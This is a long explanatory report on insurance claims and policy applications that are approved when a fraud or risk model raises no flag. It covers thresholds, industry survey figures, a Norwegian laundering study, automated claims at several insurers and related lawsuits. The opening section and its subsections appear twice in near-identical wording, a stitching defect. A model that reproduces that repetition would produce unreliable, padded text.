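# Insurance claims and applications that no human independently reviews because a model raised no flag

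## What it means for a case to pass without a flag

Insurers use statistical models to decide which cases a person should review. A case is either a claim, which is a customer's request for payment after a loss, or an application for a policy. The model uses the data on the case to score the chance of fraud or the risk of insuring the applicant. A high score flags the case and sends it to a person. Cases without a flag move on towards payment or a policy. Some get there with no human step, which insurers call straight-through processing. Others go through an employee who treats the absence of a flag as clearance.

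Adjusters, underwriters and fraud investigators would otherwise judge these cases. An adjuster checks that the policy was in force and covers the event, estimates the damage or sends someone to do it, and settles the amount of the claim. An underwriter reviews applications and decides whether to insure the applicant, in which risk class and at what price. The special investigation unit (SIU) looks into suspected fraud by interviewing the people involved, comparing documents and inspecting damage, which takes far longer than ordinary claims handling. An adjuster who finds something odd can also refer an unflagged claim to the SIU, but only if an adjuster reads the claim.

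### From score to flag

Flagging is older than machine learning. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, describe the traditional method as a cycle in which business rules drawn from earlier investigations flag a claim, an expert investigates it, and the insurer adjusts the rules based on the findings. The method relies heavily on the expert's knowledge, investigations are slow and costly, and someone has to keep rewriting the rules because fraud changes. Models take over part of that work. Typically, a model estimates P(fraud | x) = f(x), the probability of fraud given x, the facts the insurer holds about the claim.

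For a motor claim, those facts are fairly ordinary. In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) studied a couple of million claims from one insurer. Their data includes the policyholder's age, how many months into the contract the accident happened, the number of claims in the past five years, whether someone called the police, how many days the customer took to report the accident, and the amount claimed. They then linked every claim to its policyholder, broker, garage and damage expert, so that a claim sharing any of these with known frauds scores higher. Using both kinds of data detected fraud better than using the claim data alone.

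To turn a probability into a flag, the insurer has to choose a threshold, the score above which a claim goes to a person. It could set the threshold where the expected saving from an investigation equals its cost. But the number of investigators often determines the threshold, since, as Óskarsdóttir and colleagues note, organisations rarely have the time or resources to investigate every suspicious claim.

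Whether a claim passes without a flag can depend on the other claims and the insurer's staffing as well as on the claim itself. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and its special investigations unit can take on 800. The insurer flags the 800 claims with the highest scores, so the threshold is the score of the 800th claim, say 0.12. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about one in nine claims scored at 0.11 is fraudulent, but all of them pass without a flag. Suppose a hailstorm then brings in another 50,000 claims, some with high scores, and the unit hires nobody. The threshold rises, and some claims that would have been flagged before the storm now pass with exactly the same facts.

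### Why a flag may be missing

The most reassuring explanation for a missing flag is that the model had the facts it needed and gave the case a low score because it resembled earlier ones that caused no problems.

If the system displays only flags, an adjuster cannot distinguish a claim just under the threshold from one far below it. Claims scored 0.11 and 0.001 both arrive without a flag, and the adjuster cannot tell that the special investigations unit (SIU) would have taken the first with slightly more staff.

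A claim may also pass without a flag because the model never scored it. This can happen when the claim arrives by an unusual route or belongs to a type of cover that the model does not handle. More often, I suspect, the model scores the claim but has little data to base the score on.

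## What it means for a case to pass without a flag

Insurance companies use statistical models to decide which cases a person should look at. A case is either a claim, which is a customer's request for payment after a loss, or an application, which is a request for a policy. The model uses the data on each case to score the chance of fraud or the risk that the applicant would bring. Cases with a high score are flagged and sent to a person. Cases without a flag move on towards payment or a policy. Some get there with no human step, which insurers call straight-through processing. Others go to an employee who sees that the model raised no flag and treats that as clearance.

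Three groups of staff would otherwise judge these cases. Adjusters handle claims. They check that the policy was in force and covers the event, estimate the damage or send someone to do it, and settle the amount. Underwriters decide whether to insure an applicant, in which risk class and at what price. The special investigation unit (SIU) looks into suspected fraud by interviewing the people involved, comparing documents and inspecting damage, which takes far longer than ordinary claims handling. An adjuster who finds something odd can refer a claim to the SIU even if the model raised no flag, but only if an adjuster reads the claim.

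### From score to flag

Insurers flagged suspicious claims before they used machine learning. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (Campo and Antonio, 2024) describes the traditional method as a cycle in which business rules drawn from earlier investigations flag a claim, an expert investigates it, and the insurer adjusts the rules based on what the expert finds. This method relies heavily on the expert's knowledge, and investigations are slow and costly. The rules also need constant rewriting because fraud changes. Models take over part of this work. Usually, a model estimates P(fraud | x) = f(x), the probability of fraud given x, where x is the list of facts the insurer has about the claim.

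For a motor claim, those facts are fairly mundane. In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance*, Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) studied a couple of million claims from one insurer. The facts they used include the policyholder's age, the months between the start of the contract and the accident, the number of claims in the past five years, whether someone called the police, how many days the customer took to report the accident, and the claim amount. They then linked every claim to the policyholders, brokers, garages and damage experts involved, so that a claim with close ties to known frauds scored higher. Combining both kinds of data improved fraud detection.

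To turn a model's probability into a flag, the insurer has to choose a threshold, the score above which a claim goes to a person. It could set the threshold where the expected saving from an investigation equals its cost. In practice, the number of investigators often determines the threshold because, as Óskarsdóttir and colleagues note, organisations typically lack the time and resources to investigate every suspicious claim.

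Whether a claim passes without a flag can depend on the rest of the queue and the staffing budget as well as on the claim itself. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and its special investigation unit (SIU) can take on 800. The insurer flags the 800 claims with the highest scores, so the 800th claim's score is the threshold. If that score is 0.12, a claim at 0.11 passes without a flag, although about one in nine such claims is fraudulent if the model's probabilities are accurate. Now suppose a hailstorm brings in another 50,000 claims, some of them with high scores, and the SIU hires nobody. The threshold rises, and a claim that would have been flagged before the storm can now pass on the same facts.

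### Why a flag may be missing

The most reassuring explanation for why a case wasn't flagged is that the model had the facts it needed and gave the case a low score because it resembled earlier cases that caused no trouble.

If the system displays only flags, a claim that scored 0.11, just under the threshold, looks the same to the adjuster as one that scored 0.001. The adjuster cannot tell that a slightly larger SIU would have taken the first claim.

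A claim can pass without a flag because the model never scored it or had little data to score it on. It may go unscored because the system was down or because the model does not handle that type of cover. Where data is thin, very different customers can look the same. The count of past claims is zero for a careful driver of twenty years' standing, and it may also be zero for someone who joined from another insurer last month. A network score has the same weakness, since a garage with no links to known frauds may be honest or may never have been investigated.

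A case with missing data may pass or go to a human, depending on the system's default. A fraud model usually stops only the cases it flags, so a case it could not assess properly goes through. Some health insurers use the opposite default for prior authorisation, the advance permission that a patient needs for certain treatments. In the 2025 health survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, one insurer described a model that either approves a request or sends it to a person for normal review. Another described a vendor's system that uses past requests reviewed by clinicians to estimate the probability that a treatment is medically necessary, and approves the request if that probability passes a set threshold. If such a system cannot produce an estimate, the request stays with a human.

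The last possibility is that the case has a problem the model was never built to detect. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues point out that garages and hospitals may overcharge, but they restrict their own model to fraud by policyholders, so a garage that pads an honest customer's bill falls outside its target. Campo and Antonio cite earlier work showing that fraudsters change their tactics in response to detection systems, so that a model trained on old cases gradually becomes worse at detecting new ones. Many errors also involve no fraud, and a low fraud score is no evidence that the policy covers the loss or that the amount is right. Several health insurers told the NAIC that they were exploring a separate model to pick out claims at risk of overpayment or underpayment for a person to check.

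An insurer can tell these situations apart afterwards if it stores the score, the threshold on that day and a record of missing data, but not if it stores only the flags. The false omission rate, the share of unflagged cases that are bad, is an average across all these situations.

### Whether anyone reviewed the case

Independent human review can be missing in three ways, only one of which involves full automation. In straight-through processing, no person sees the case before the claim is paid or the policy takes effect. In the second, an employee approves an unflagged case along with many others, without examining it. The third is the hardest to classify. An employee reads the case, but only after seeing that the model raised no flag, and may rely on that result when a document is ambiguous. Independent review means judging a case from its own evidence, and an employee who started with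 the model's result may or may not have done that.

An ordinary audit trail does not distinguish these three kinds of case well. Straight-through cases are easy to identify because they have no employee's name attached. For the other two, the log may show a name, a time and an approval whether the employee spent four seconds on the file or forty minutes.

A person may still have reviewed a claim even if the special investigation unit (SIU) never opened a fraud file on it. In the data of Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, less than one per cent of all claims a year went through a formal fraud investigation, and fewer than half of those investigations found fraud. The insurer settled most claims without an investigation, so some fraud certainly went undetected. But the parties in the same data include experts who evaluate the loss, and an expert may well have inspected the car. An adjuster may also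 have checked the cover, negotiated the repair estimate and phoned the customer. The adjuster probably did not ask whether the collision was staged, because estimating the cost of a repair does not require it.

### How common full automation is

The best public figures come from four surveys in which the NAIC asked US insurers how they use artificial intelligence and machine learning. The surveys cover car insurance (2021), homeowners and life insurance (both 2023) and health insurance (2025), so only the last is recent. They count companies and models rather than claims or policies, so a company that automates two per cent of its claims is counted the same as one that automates seventy per cent.

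NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, based on companies' answers from May and June 2023, is the most detailed source on the human role. It sorts models by their influence on the decision. "Automation" means that no human intervenes in execution, "augmentation" that the model suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "support" that the model supplies information without suggesting an answer. Of the 49 companies that answered the question on automated approval or denial, 35 were using, planning or exploring it, and 29 had it in production.

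| Use of the model (life insurance, 2023) | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the time to issue a policy | 32 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Automated approval or denial | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Assigning the risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Input to a non-automated approval or denial | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Automation was already the most common setting in life underwriting three years ago. But the labels should be read with caution, since companies put 11 models under "automation" in the row for decisions that are by definition not automated. Presumably the model runs by itself and a person decides afterwards. It is also unclear how many companies could have identified which policies took the automated route. When asked whether they track contracts issued using AI against those that go through full underwriting, 55 of 94 said no, though NAIC staff thought that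 many of them probably keep track manually.

Gaffney (2023) summarised the homeowners survey for the regulators in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*. About half of the underwriting models were automated, but over 60 per cent of those for claims triage (sorting claims by the handling they need) and for subrogation (recovering money from whoever caused the loss) augmented a human decision. Most models that refer claims for fraud investigation also augmented a human decision. Only a couple of companies were even researching the use of AI to approve or deny claims. Comparing all four surveys in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) also find that AI in claims and fraud detection more often assists a person than replaces one.

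A fraud referral model is said to "augment" human decisions because an investigator takes up the claims it flags. The label applies whether or not anyone examines the rest, so an insurer could truthfully report using an augmentation model for fraud referral while paying every unflagged claim automatically.

The health survey came closest to covering this directly, with a question on "auto-decision on non-fraudulent claims", meaning the fast-tracking of claims that the system classifies as clean. Of 76 insurers in the individual market, 29 were using, planning or exploring it, and 18 of them, just under a quarter of the 76, had it in production. Slightly more, 22, had a model in production to detect and refer suspect claims. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives the counts for the other markets: 20 of 67 insurers for small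 employers, 18 of 66 for large ones and 9 of 18 for student plans were using, planning or exploring automatic decisions. The label "non-fraudulent" is unverified, because the system establishes only that a claim scored low and nobody has checked whether it is fraudulent.

Insurers are much more willing to automate approvals than denials. In the individual market, 29 insurers had AI in production to review prior authorisations for approval and 4 had it for denial, and several said they let vendors automate only approvals. A case that no human reads was therefore likely decided in the customer's favour, at least at first.

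Comparisons between the lines of business are unreliable. The life and health surveys counted simpler statistical models that the car and homeowners surveys left out. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*, Humphreys acknowledged that the years between the first and last surveys also skew the numbers.

Newer European figures cover generative AI, which mostly means systems that produce text or images, while the fraud models described above produce a score. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to the law firm DLA Piper, systems that support human decisions are common in the survey and more autonomous ones are increasing. Another firm's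 summary, RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, reports that 64 per cent of the uses are in the back office. These figures give little idea of how many claims pass on a score alone.

US regulators may soon have better information about how insurers use AI. Mondaq reports that twelve states have been piloting an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement since March 2026, with exhibits on an insurer's AI usage, governance, high-risk models and data. It says the NAIC aims to adopt a final version in November. Cole and colleagues propose that insurers also report on AI with their annual statements. Insurers would state whether they use AI, in which functions, under what written programme and with whose data or systems. The list does not include the number of claims paid or policies issued without any human involvement.

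## How an unflagged claim reaches payment

In an invented but ordinary claim, a driver finds one morning that someone has hit her parked car and driven off, leaving a dent in the rear door and a long scrape behind it. She describes what happened in her insurer's app and adds four photos and a garage's estimate for $1,900. By the afternoon the insurer has paid her that amount less her deductible, the part of any loss that she pays herself. Before payment, the claim goes through a first report, data extraction, a coverage check, a fraud score, a damage estimate and a routing decision. Insurers arrange these steps differently, and some of the steps run at the same time.

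### From the app to the bank account

Insurers call the first report of a claim the first notice of loss. Customers used to make it by phone, and the person who answered could follow up on anything that sounded odd, such as where the car was parked or why the driver waited nine days to call. In an app, customers answer only the questions its designers thought of. At Lemonade, a US insurer that sells nearly all its policies through software, a chatbot takes 96 per cent of first notices with no human involved, according to Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Lemonade also asks customers to record a video about the claim and collects data on their behaviour patterns. The system may therefore hold more material than a call handler ever had, but if the driver's claim raises no flag, nobody asks her about anything the form left out.

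Next, software turns the documents into data. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) describes how the German insurance group does this for simple, frequent claims. Optical character recognition extracts the text of an uploaded invoice, and models check key fields, such as the invoice date and the policy number, against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, it sends the case to a person. Much of that uncertainty is about whether the software has read the page correctly, so a clear scan of a false invoice may not trigger a review. The clerk who used to type in the same figures, though not an investigator, might have noticed that the total was in a different typeface. On the automatic route, nobody looks at the invoice or the photos, although a person might not be able to tell a generated photo from a real one.

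The coverage check is mostly rules. The system checks that the policy was in force on the day, that it includes this type of event and that the amount is within the limit, and it looks up the deductible. It can do all of this correctly and still be wrong about the claim, because it takes the type of event from the customer's answer. The driver chose "hit while parked". If she reversed into a post, a different part of the policy may apply. An adjuster would compare her account with the policy wording, including the exclusions, and might ask whether she had been delivering parcels that evening, since private car policies often exclude business use. Adjusters also sometimes found cover that the customer had overlooked, such as a hire car during the repair, but without a flag nobody asks about business use or overlooked cover.

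The fraud model often scores the claim at registration, using facts such as the reporting delay, the claims history and the amount. A score calculated this early cannot reflect anything a later inspection would find. Experienced adjusters used to spot some suspicious claims themselves. In an older, undated PYMNTS interview, *How Allstate Leverages AI To Show Insurance Fraudsters The Door*, Greg Firestone, head of data science at the US insurer, expected the industry to rely less and less on adjusters' "spider-sense" and more on data. He also admitted that fast photo claims make life easier for some fraudsters and that "we don't always catch it". Allstate's system could not deny a claim without a person, which protected honest customers whose claims were flagged but did not help catch fraudulent claims that the model passed.

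Software can then price the damage from photos, or from the garage's itemised estimate and a table of part prices. An adjuster or engineer used to look at the car, or at least phone the garage, which could help or hurt the customer's claim. They might find rust in the scrape, which would mean it was months old, or a broken sensor behind the panel that no photo could show. If the insurer settles an unflagged claim from photos, it pays for the visible damage regardless of when it happened, and the driver may discover the broken sensor a month later.

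The last step is routing, where a fraud flag is only one of several reasons to involve a person. The amount may be too high for automatic settlement, or the type of loss may always need an adjuster. Lemonade's bot sends claims that raise concerns or that it has no authority to settle to a specialist, whom it picks by expertise and workload. The driver's claim is small, common and unflagged, so it goes to payment. In the older process, whoever approved the payment had usually seen most of the file and could notice an odd combination, such as a three-week-old policy, an unfamiliar garage and a scrape at the height of a post rather than a bumper. A good fraud model also combines the facts it has, probably better than a tired adjuster does. But it can't use the height of the scrape, which is visible only in the photo, unless some other software measures it.

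Under the old process, adjusters with too many open files surely skipped visits and paid small claims after only a phone call. But even a hurried adjuster could notice a problem by chance, and a Norwegian insurer's records show how that happens.

### The Fremtind study

*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) examines claims that private customers made to Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, between January 2020 and December 2025. Goldar works at Fremtind, which supplied the data. The company resolves 99.9 per cent of claims without an investigation and treats them as legitimate, though an ordinary claims handler may still have worked on many of them.

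In the remaining 0.1 per cent, investigators either drop the suspicion, keep it but lack enough evidence to go to the police, or report the customer. Some of these inquiries lead to a second inquiry into money laundering. A typical scheme is to insure a stolen car and then report it damaged, so that the payout turns stolen property into money that looks clean. If Fremtind still suspects laundering after the inquiry, it sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. Insurers are not allowed to deny a claim only because they suspect laundering, since the denial could tip off the customer, but they can refuse to pay if they also suspect fraud. The study therefore focuses on claims where Fremtind suspected both laundering and fraud.

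Fremtind had denied and reported all 148 of these laundering cases. The data also include 1,582 claims that investigators concluded were fraud and 1,800 in which they found signs of fraud but too little evidence. About 2.5 million other claims, from 850,000 customers, were never investigated. The study counts them as legitimate, although some may be undiscovered fraud.

Goldar and colleagues gave their models 66 facts about each claim, all available immediately after registration. These facts cover the customer's insurance products, past claims and premiums, the claim itself, contact with the insurer, signs of financial trouble, roles in companies, and personal details such as age and income. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained three versions to find different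 things, and always tested them on claims later than the training claims.

Their main measure builds on the capture rate, the share of all bad cases that a model flags. Fremtind did not want to disclose how many claims it can review, but it considered 2 to 6 per cent realistic, so the measure averages over that range:

weighted capture rate = 0.25 × R(2%) + 0.50 × R(4%) + 0.25 × R(6%)

Here R(b) is the share of laundering cases found among the top-ranked b of claims. A random ranking would score 4 per cent.

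| What the model learned to find | Weighted capture rate | Range over four test periods | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundering only | 53.2% | 46.3–65.7% | 1.4% |
| Each investigation outcome as its own class | 57.8% | 47.0–68.1% | 2.2% |
| Any suspected fraud or laundering | 64.8% | 57.3–73.9% | 2.3% |

The version trained on all the suspicious claims together performed best, probably because fraud and laundering look alike in the data and 148 examples are very few to learn from. It caught almost two-thirds of the laundering cases. It also outperformed the rules Fremtind already uses at registration, although the insurer does not disclose by how much.

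Average precision would be 100 per cent if every laundering case ranked above every other claim. It is so low because the cases are rare and many other claims rank above them. The last test period had about 172,000 claims, including 29 laundering cases. Reviewing the top 4 per cent would mean checking nearly 6,900 claims to find about 19 of those cases, or one in every 360 claims. The reviews would also find some ordinary fraud. But reviewing 2 to 6 per cent of claims would mean reviewing twenty to sixty times the share that Fremtind now investigates, so most reviews would presumably be brief. The workload in practice would also differ, since the study kept only one claim per customer and left out some legitimate claims from periods with few investigations.

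About ten of the 29 laundering cases would have had no flag. The 65 per cent also covers only cases that Fremtind already knew about. Any laundering claim that had gone undetected would be among the 2.5 million counted as legitimate, so flagging it would have counted as a false alarm and passing it as a correct decision. The model would probably capture a smaller share of all laundering, because it learned to recognise the kinds of cases that Fremtind already finds, but the actual share is unknown.

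The known cases are uncertain too, because the label "laundering" records the insurer's own conclusion. Its investigators reached that conclusion after limited work, without telling the customer or getting regular feedback from the authorities. Goldar and colleagues searched Norwegian court records and found no money laundering prosecution in any of the reported cases.

### A chassis number and a broken door

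The study's appendix describes three investigations, and two of them began with a physical inspection.

One customer claimed for a damaged sports car worth about $80,000. During the routine loss assessment, Fremtind priced parts to find out whether the repair would cost more than the insured value, and discovered that the car's interior and equipment did not match the official records for its chassis number. A technical inspection found that someone had tampered with the number engraved in the engine compartment, where the paint was fresh and the lettering irregular. The car's electronic control systems contained a different number, and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration confirmed that it belonged to a vehicle reported stolen abroad. The car had also changed hands several times in a short period within a small network of people and companies. Fremtind suspected organised vehicle crime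 and reported the case.

Another customer reported a burglary and claimed about $90,000 for stolen items. At the inspection, the damage to the door did not look like forced entry, so the case went to the fraud investigators. They found that the customer had reported identical items stolen before and that several of them had been on sale online. An outside locksmith concluded that someone had faked the damage. The customer had no purchase documents for most of the items, said many were gifts, and would not let Fremtind contact the friends and relatives who had supposedly given them. Fremtind rejected the claim and went to the police. It also filed a money laundering report after concluding that the household's reported income could not explain the value of the goods. The investigator did not ask for bank statements, which might have strengthened or weakened the laundering suspicion.

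The decisive clues were the car's interior and the marks on the door. Neither was in the data at registration, and someone found each while doing an ordinary job, pricing a repair or inspecting a break-in. A fraud score can use only the evidence that exists when the model calculates it, whereas an inspection produces new evidence. If an insurer skips the inspection because a claim has no flag, nobody collects that evidence, and the file still looks clean.

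The model might still have flagged both claims. The burglary customer's earlier theft claims, for instance, are the kind of history it uses. Goldar and colleagues do not report how it ranked these cases. Most insurers would also send both claims to a person because of their size alone.

The remaining case is closer in size to the claims that insurers automate. A man claimed about $2,000 for a damaged television, and his order confirmation looked cropped and manipulated. The retailer confirmed that the purchase was genuine but had registered it to a company with which he was associated. He could not document that the company had transferred the television to him, so Fremtind reported the case even though the suspicion of forgery was wrong. Software that extracted the price and date from the order confirmation might have found nothing wrong. It is doubtful that much would have been lost as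 a result, and the researchers think the case would probably end in a minor penalty.

Fremtind now depends on a few experienced handlers to decide which claims to escalate, so the result varies with who is available and who has left. That is a good reason to rank all claims by model, as the researchers propose, but they intend the ranking to direct investigators. If Fremtind instead paid every claim ranked outside the top 4 per cent without human review, it could expect to pay roughly a third of the laundering cases that it actually stopped.

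### Honest claims with the wrong payment

Even if the driver's claim is honest, the payment may be wrong. The insurer may pay for a loss that the policy excludes, forget the deductible, pay the same invoice twice or use the wrong price for a door. A low fraud score is not evidence against any of these errors. Lemonade lists among its business risks that its algorithms may "overpay claims" or write policies that it should not write.

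Customers have good reason to complain about an underpayment if they notice it, but little reason to report an overpayment. Underpayments can be hard to notice because few people know what their five-year-old car was worth the day before the accident, and customers are unlikely to check a payment closely when it arrives within the hour.

A dispute over written-off cars in Tennessee shows how such an error could run through thousands of unflagged claims. State Farm, a large US home and car insurer, based its payouts on valuation data from another company, Audatex. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Appeal in Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2025) reports that the lead plaintiff objected to an adjustment for the usual behaviour of buyers and sellers, which the insurer calls a typical negotiation adjustment. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled ten to seven that about 90,000 policyholders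 could not sue over it as a class (Bongat, *State Farm beats 90,000-member class action over total-loss car valuations*, 2026). The majority held that State Farm was entitled to show that it had paid individual owners fair market value (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the adjustment was right. If the adjustment was wrong, the error ran in the same direction on claim after claim, and no single claim would have stood out.

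Homeowners have made similar accusations. A federal court in California has certified a class of nearly 200,000 who allege that State Farm systematically underpaid them, according to *Calif. Homeowners Win Cert. In State Farm Underpayment Suit* (Patti, 2025). In May 2026 the state's insurance department began proceedings that could suspend the company's licence over its handling of claims from the January 2025 wildfires. State Farm acknowledges that it mishandled some of these claims but denies that this was a general practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge denies move to dismiss State Farm collusion lawsuit* (2026). None of these disputes is about a fraud model, and human adjusters can underpay claims too. To find such errors, an insurer has to recalculate a sample of payments, including some on claims that looked unremarkable.

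### Where a person still approves

As of the end of 2025, Lemonade automated roughly 55 per cent of its claims from start to finish, processing them instantly or almost instantly. The fastest payments take two seconds. Lemonade pays many simple theft and standard pet claims almost at once, but "in many cases" a person also reviews the incident before approval. Some property damage and liability claims take longer.

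The 55 per cent is a share of claims rather than of money, so a claim for a small vet's bill counts as much as one for a burnt-out kitchen. It includes declined claims as well as paid ones, because Lemonade's bot can do both. People are involved in the other 45 per cent, but they may not review those claims independently. The specialist who opens one gets instructions for the next steps, alerts about suspicious activity and, where possible, a coverage decision that the system has already made. Lemonade does not report how often its specialists reach a different conclusion.

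Insurers want fewer human steps because this saves money. Lemonade says it has cut the cost of handling a pet claim from $65 to $14, which leaves little money to pay someone to read the vet's notes. Allianz's pet business in Germany is at a similar stage, and it fully automated the processing of 49.7 per cent of claims in 2025. Customers there can always reach a human contact, but that mainly helps those who are unhappy with the result, since customers who are paid quickly have little reason to ask why.

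Allianz's Project Nemo in Australia has a different design. It deals with food that spoils when a storm cuts the power, a type of claim that arrives in large numbers just when adjusters are busy with damaged houses. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a claim for AUD 250 through seven AI agents, programs that each carry out one part of the task:

1. A planner starts the workflow and coordinates the others.
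2. A cyber agent watches over data security.
3. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food.
4. A weather agent confirms that there was a weather event matching the claim.
5. A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
6. A payout agent works out the amount.
7. An audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for a human, who decides on the payment.

The claim reaches that human within five minutes. The weather check improves on much manual handling, because a handler with hundreds of spoiled-food claims is unlikely to look up the storm for each one. Neither the check nor an adjuster arriving four days later could establish that the fridge had any food in it.

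In that account, from November 2025, Allianz's chief transformation officer for services, Maria Janssen, said that payout decisions "are never automated". In March 2026, the company was less definite. It said that human oversight "remains decisive" and that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but it did not mention a person approving every payment. Both statements can be true if one employee confirms ordinary payments and a more experienced one handles rejections. The later wording would also fit a system that pays unflagged claims automatically and refers a claim to a person only when it might be rejected. The two accounts therefore do not establish whether a person reviews an unflagged claim before it is paid.

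Even under the stricter description, the employee starts from a summary of the agents' conclusions. An employee who approves a claim from the summary alone mostly confirms that the agents agreed with each other. That may be a sensible amount of effort for AUD 250 of groceries. Allianz also trains employees to challenge the system's recommendations and compares its outputs with the outcomes of claims, which should reveal some errors that individual approvals miss.

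For motor and property claims, Allianz has a separate tool, Insurance Copilot, which makes recommendations. A claims handler must verify the information and decides on coverage and payment. Of the systems described here, this one keeps the handler's role closest to the adjuster's old job, though how close depends on how much the handler verifies when the tool has found nothing wrong.

### Who gets the extra questions

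An honest customer whose claim isn't flagged gets paid quickly and faces few questions. A flag can mean more paperwork and weeks of waiting, even if the insurer eventually pays in full. It therefore matters how often different groups of customers are flagged, which is the subject of *Huskey v. State Farm*, a lawsuit in the federal court for northern Illinois.

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, sued State Farm in December 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits discrimination in housing, and another homeowner later joined her. Their lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, allege in *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit* that the company's algorithms flag Black policyholders' claims for greater scrutiny than white policyholders' claims. The proposed class is Black homeowners in certain states who had to send additional documents, dealt with claims handlers three or more times, or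 waited more than a month for a decision. State Farm responded that it treats all customers fairly and is dedicated to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously", Courthouse News reported.

Huskey's original complaint, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2022), relies on a survey of about 800 Black and white State Farm homeowners. A survey can show that one group had a harder time with its claims, but not, by itself, that an algorithm was responsible. Adjusters may treat people differently without any software, and the groups' claims may differ in size or type.

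In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed parts of the case but allowed the central claim to proceed. She found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

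A February 2024 order in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to algorithmic tools for separating potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. The magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools before arguing about their effects.

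The plaintiffs also demanded documents from seven outside companies, including the data firm Verisk Analytics, but the court put those demands on hold in April 2024. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' request to make the company hand over more evidence. The two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued. The court had not certified a class or decided whether State Farm's tools treat Black homeowners differently.

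## How an unflagged application becomes a policy

The price a life insurer sets at the start may bind it for twenty or thirty years, so insurers have traditionally examined applicants closely. In full underwriting, an examiner measures the applicant's height, weight and blood pressure and takes blood and urine samples. An underwriter then reads the laboratory results and the application, and sometimes asks the applicant's doctor for records. Accelerated underwriting skips the examination and samples for applicants who look like good risks on other evidence. Seeman and Herzog's *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024) dates the first US programmes to 2012 and most of them to 2017 and 2018.

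Life insurance offers the best measurements of what happens when an insurer approves cases without a full review. An insurer can randomly select some fast-path applicants, put them through full underwriting, and compare the two results.

### From application to offer

Whether an applicant can use the fast path depends first on age and the amount of cover. Klein and Li (2023) surveyed 24 US life insurers for the *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* and found that the most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and cover of $100,000 to $1 million. On average, 59 per cent of applications qualified for consideration. The limits have risen since. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting trends*, which surveyed 27 US insurers in autumn 2024, found an average upper limit of $2.5 million.

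The applicant then answers questions about weight, tobacco, illnesses and treatment, usually in an electronic form and sometimes in a phone interview. Nobody measures anything, so the insurer knows only the weight the applicant reports.

Next, the insurer orders outside records to check those answers. All the insurers in Munich Re's survey routinely used prescription histories, driving records and data from MIB, an exchange through which life insurers share coded information about earlier applications. Over half used credit data at least occasionally. A prescription for insulin contradicts an applicant who denies having diabetes. An empty prescription history is harder to interpret, because the applicant may be healthy or may have avoided doctors for ten years. Electronic health records would help with some of these cases, and more than 40 per cent of the insurers ranked them as the most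 protective source. But only a quarter used them routinely before issuing a policy, partly because the records are often missing or incomplete.

Rules and models then sort the applications. A rule might send anyone who discloses diabetes for laboratory tests. A model might estimate the probability that an applicant who denies smoking is a smoker. About half of the insurers that Klein and Li surveyed used a single algorithm both to waive the tests and to choose the risk class, which sets the price. Others used separate algorithms, or had an underwriter choose the class.

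An application that raises no concern can go straight to an offer. If the system finds a problem or cannot decide, it refers the application to an underwriter, who may ask for medical records or order the tests after all. Klein and Li asked how eligible applications ended in 2021. The figures below are percentages of all eligible applications, averaged across 17 to 19 insurers.

| Route | Policy issued | Withdrawn or not taken | Declined or postponed |
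|---|---|---|---|
| No tests and no underwriter | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| No tests, but an underwriter | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| Tests and an underwriter | 32% | 8% | 4% |

About one eligible application in seven became a policy with no test and no underwriter. The share ranged from zero at some insurers to 64 per cent at one. Twice as many policies came from the middle route, where an underwriter was involved but the amount of review varied. One insurer described its underwriters' work on accelerated cases as "light-touch". Another planned to let a machine-learning model decide who could skip the tests and to have an underwriter still look at each case as a control.

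More recent surveys show slow growth in full automation. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 US insurers, found that 12 per cent of applications in 2024 qualified for a fully automated path and another 47 per cent for an accelerated path with some human involvement. Munich Re's figure for accelerated decisions without human review was 11 per cent. The insurers in that survey predicted, on average, that 49 per cent of their business would need no underwriter by 2030. That would be a sharp acceleration, because the share of applications that skip the tests had hardly changed since 2020.

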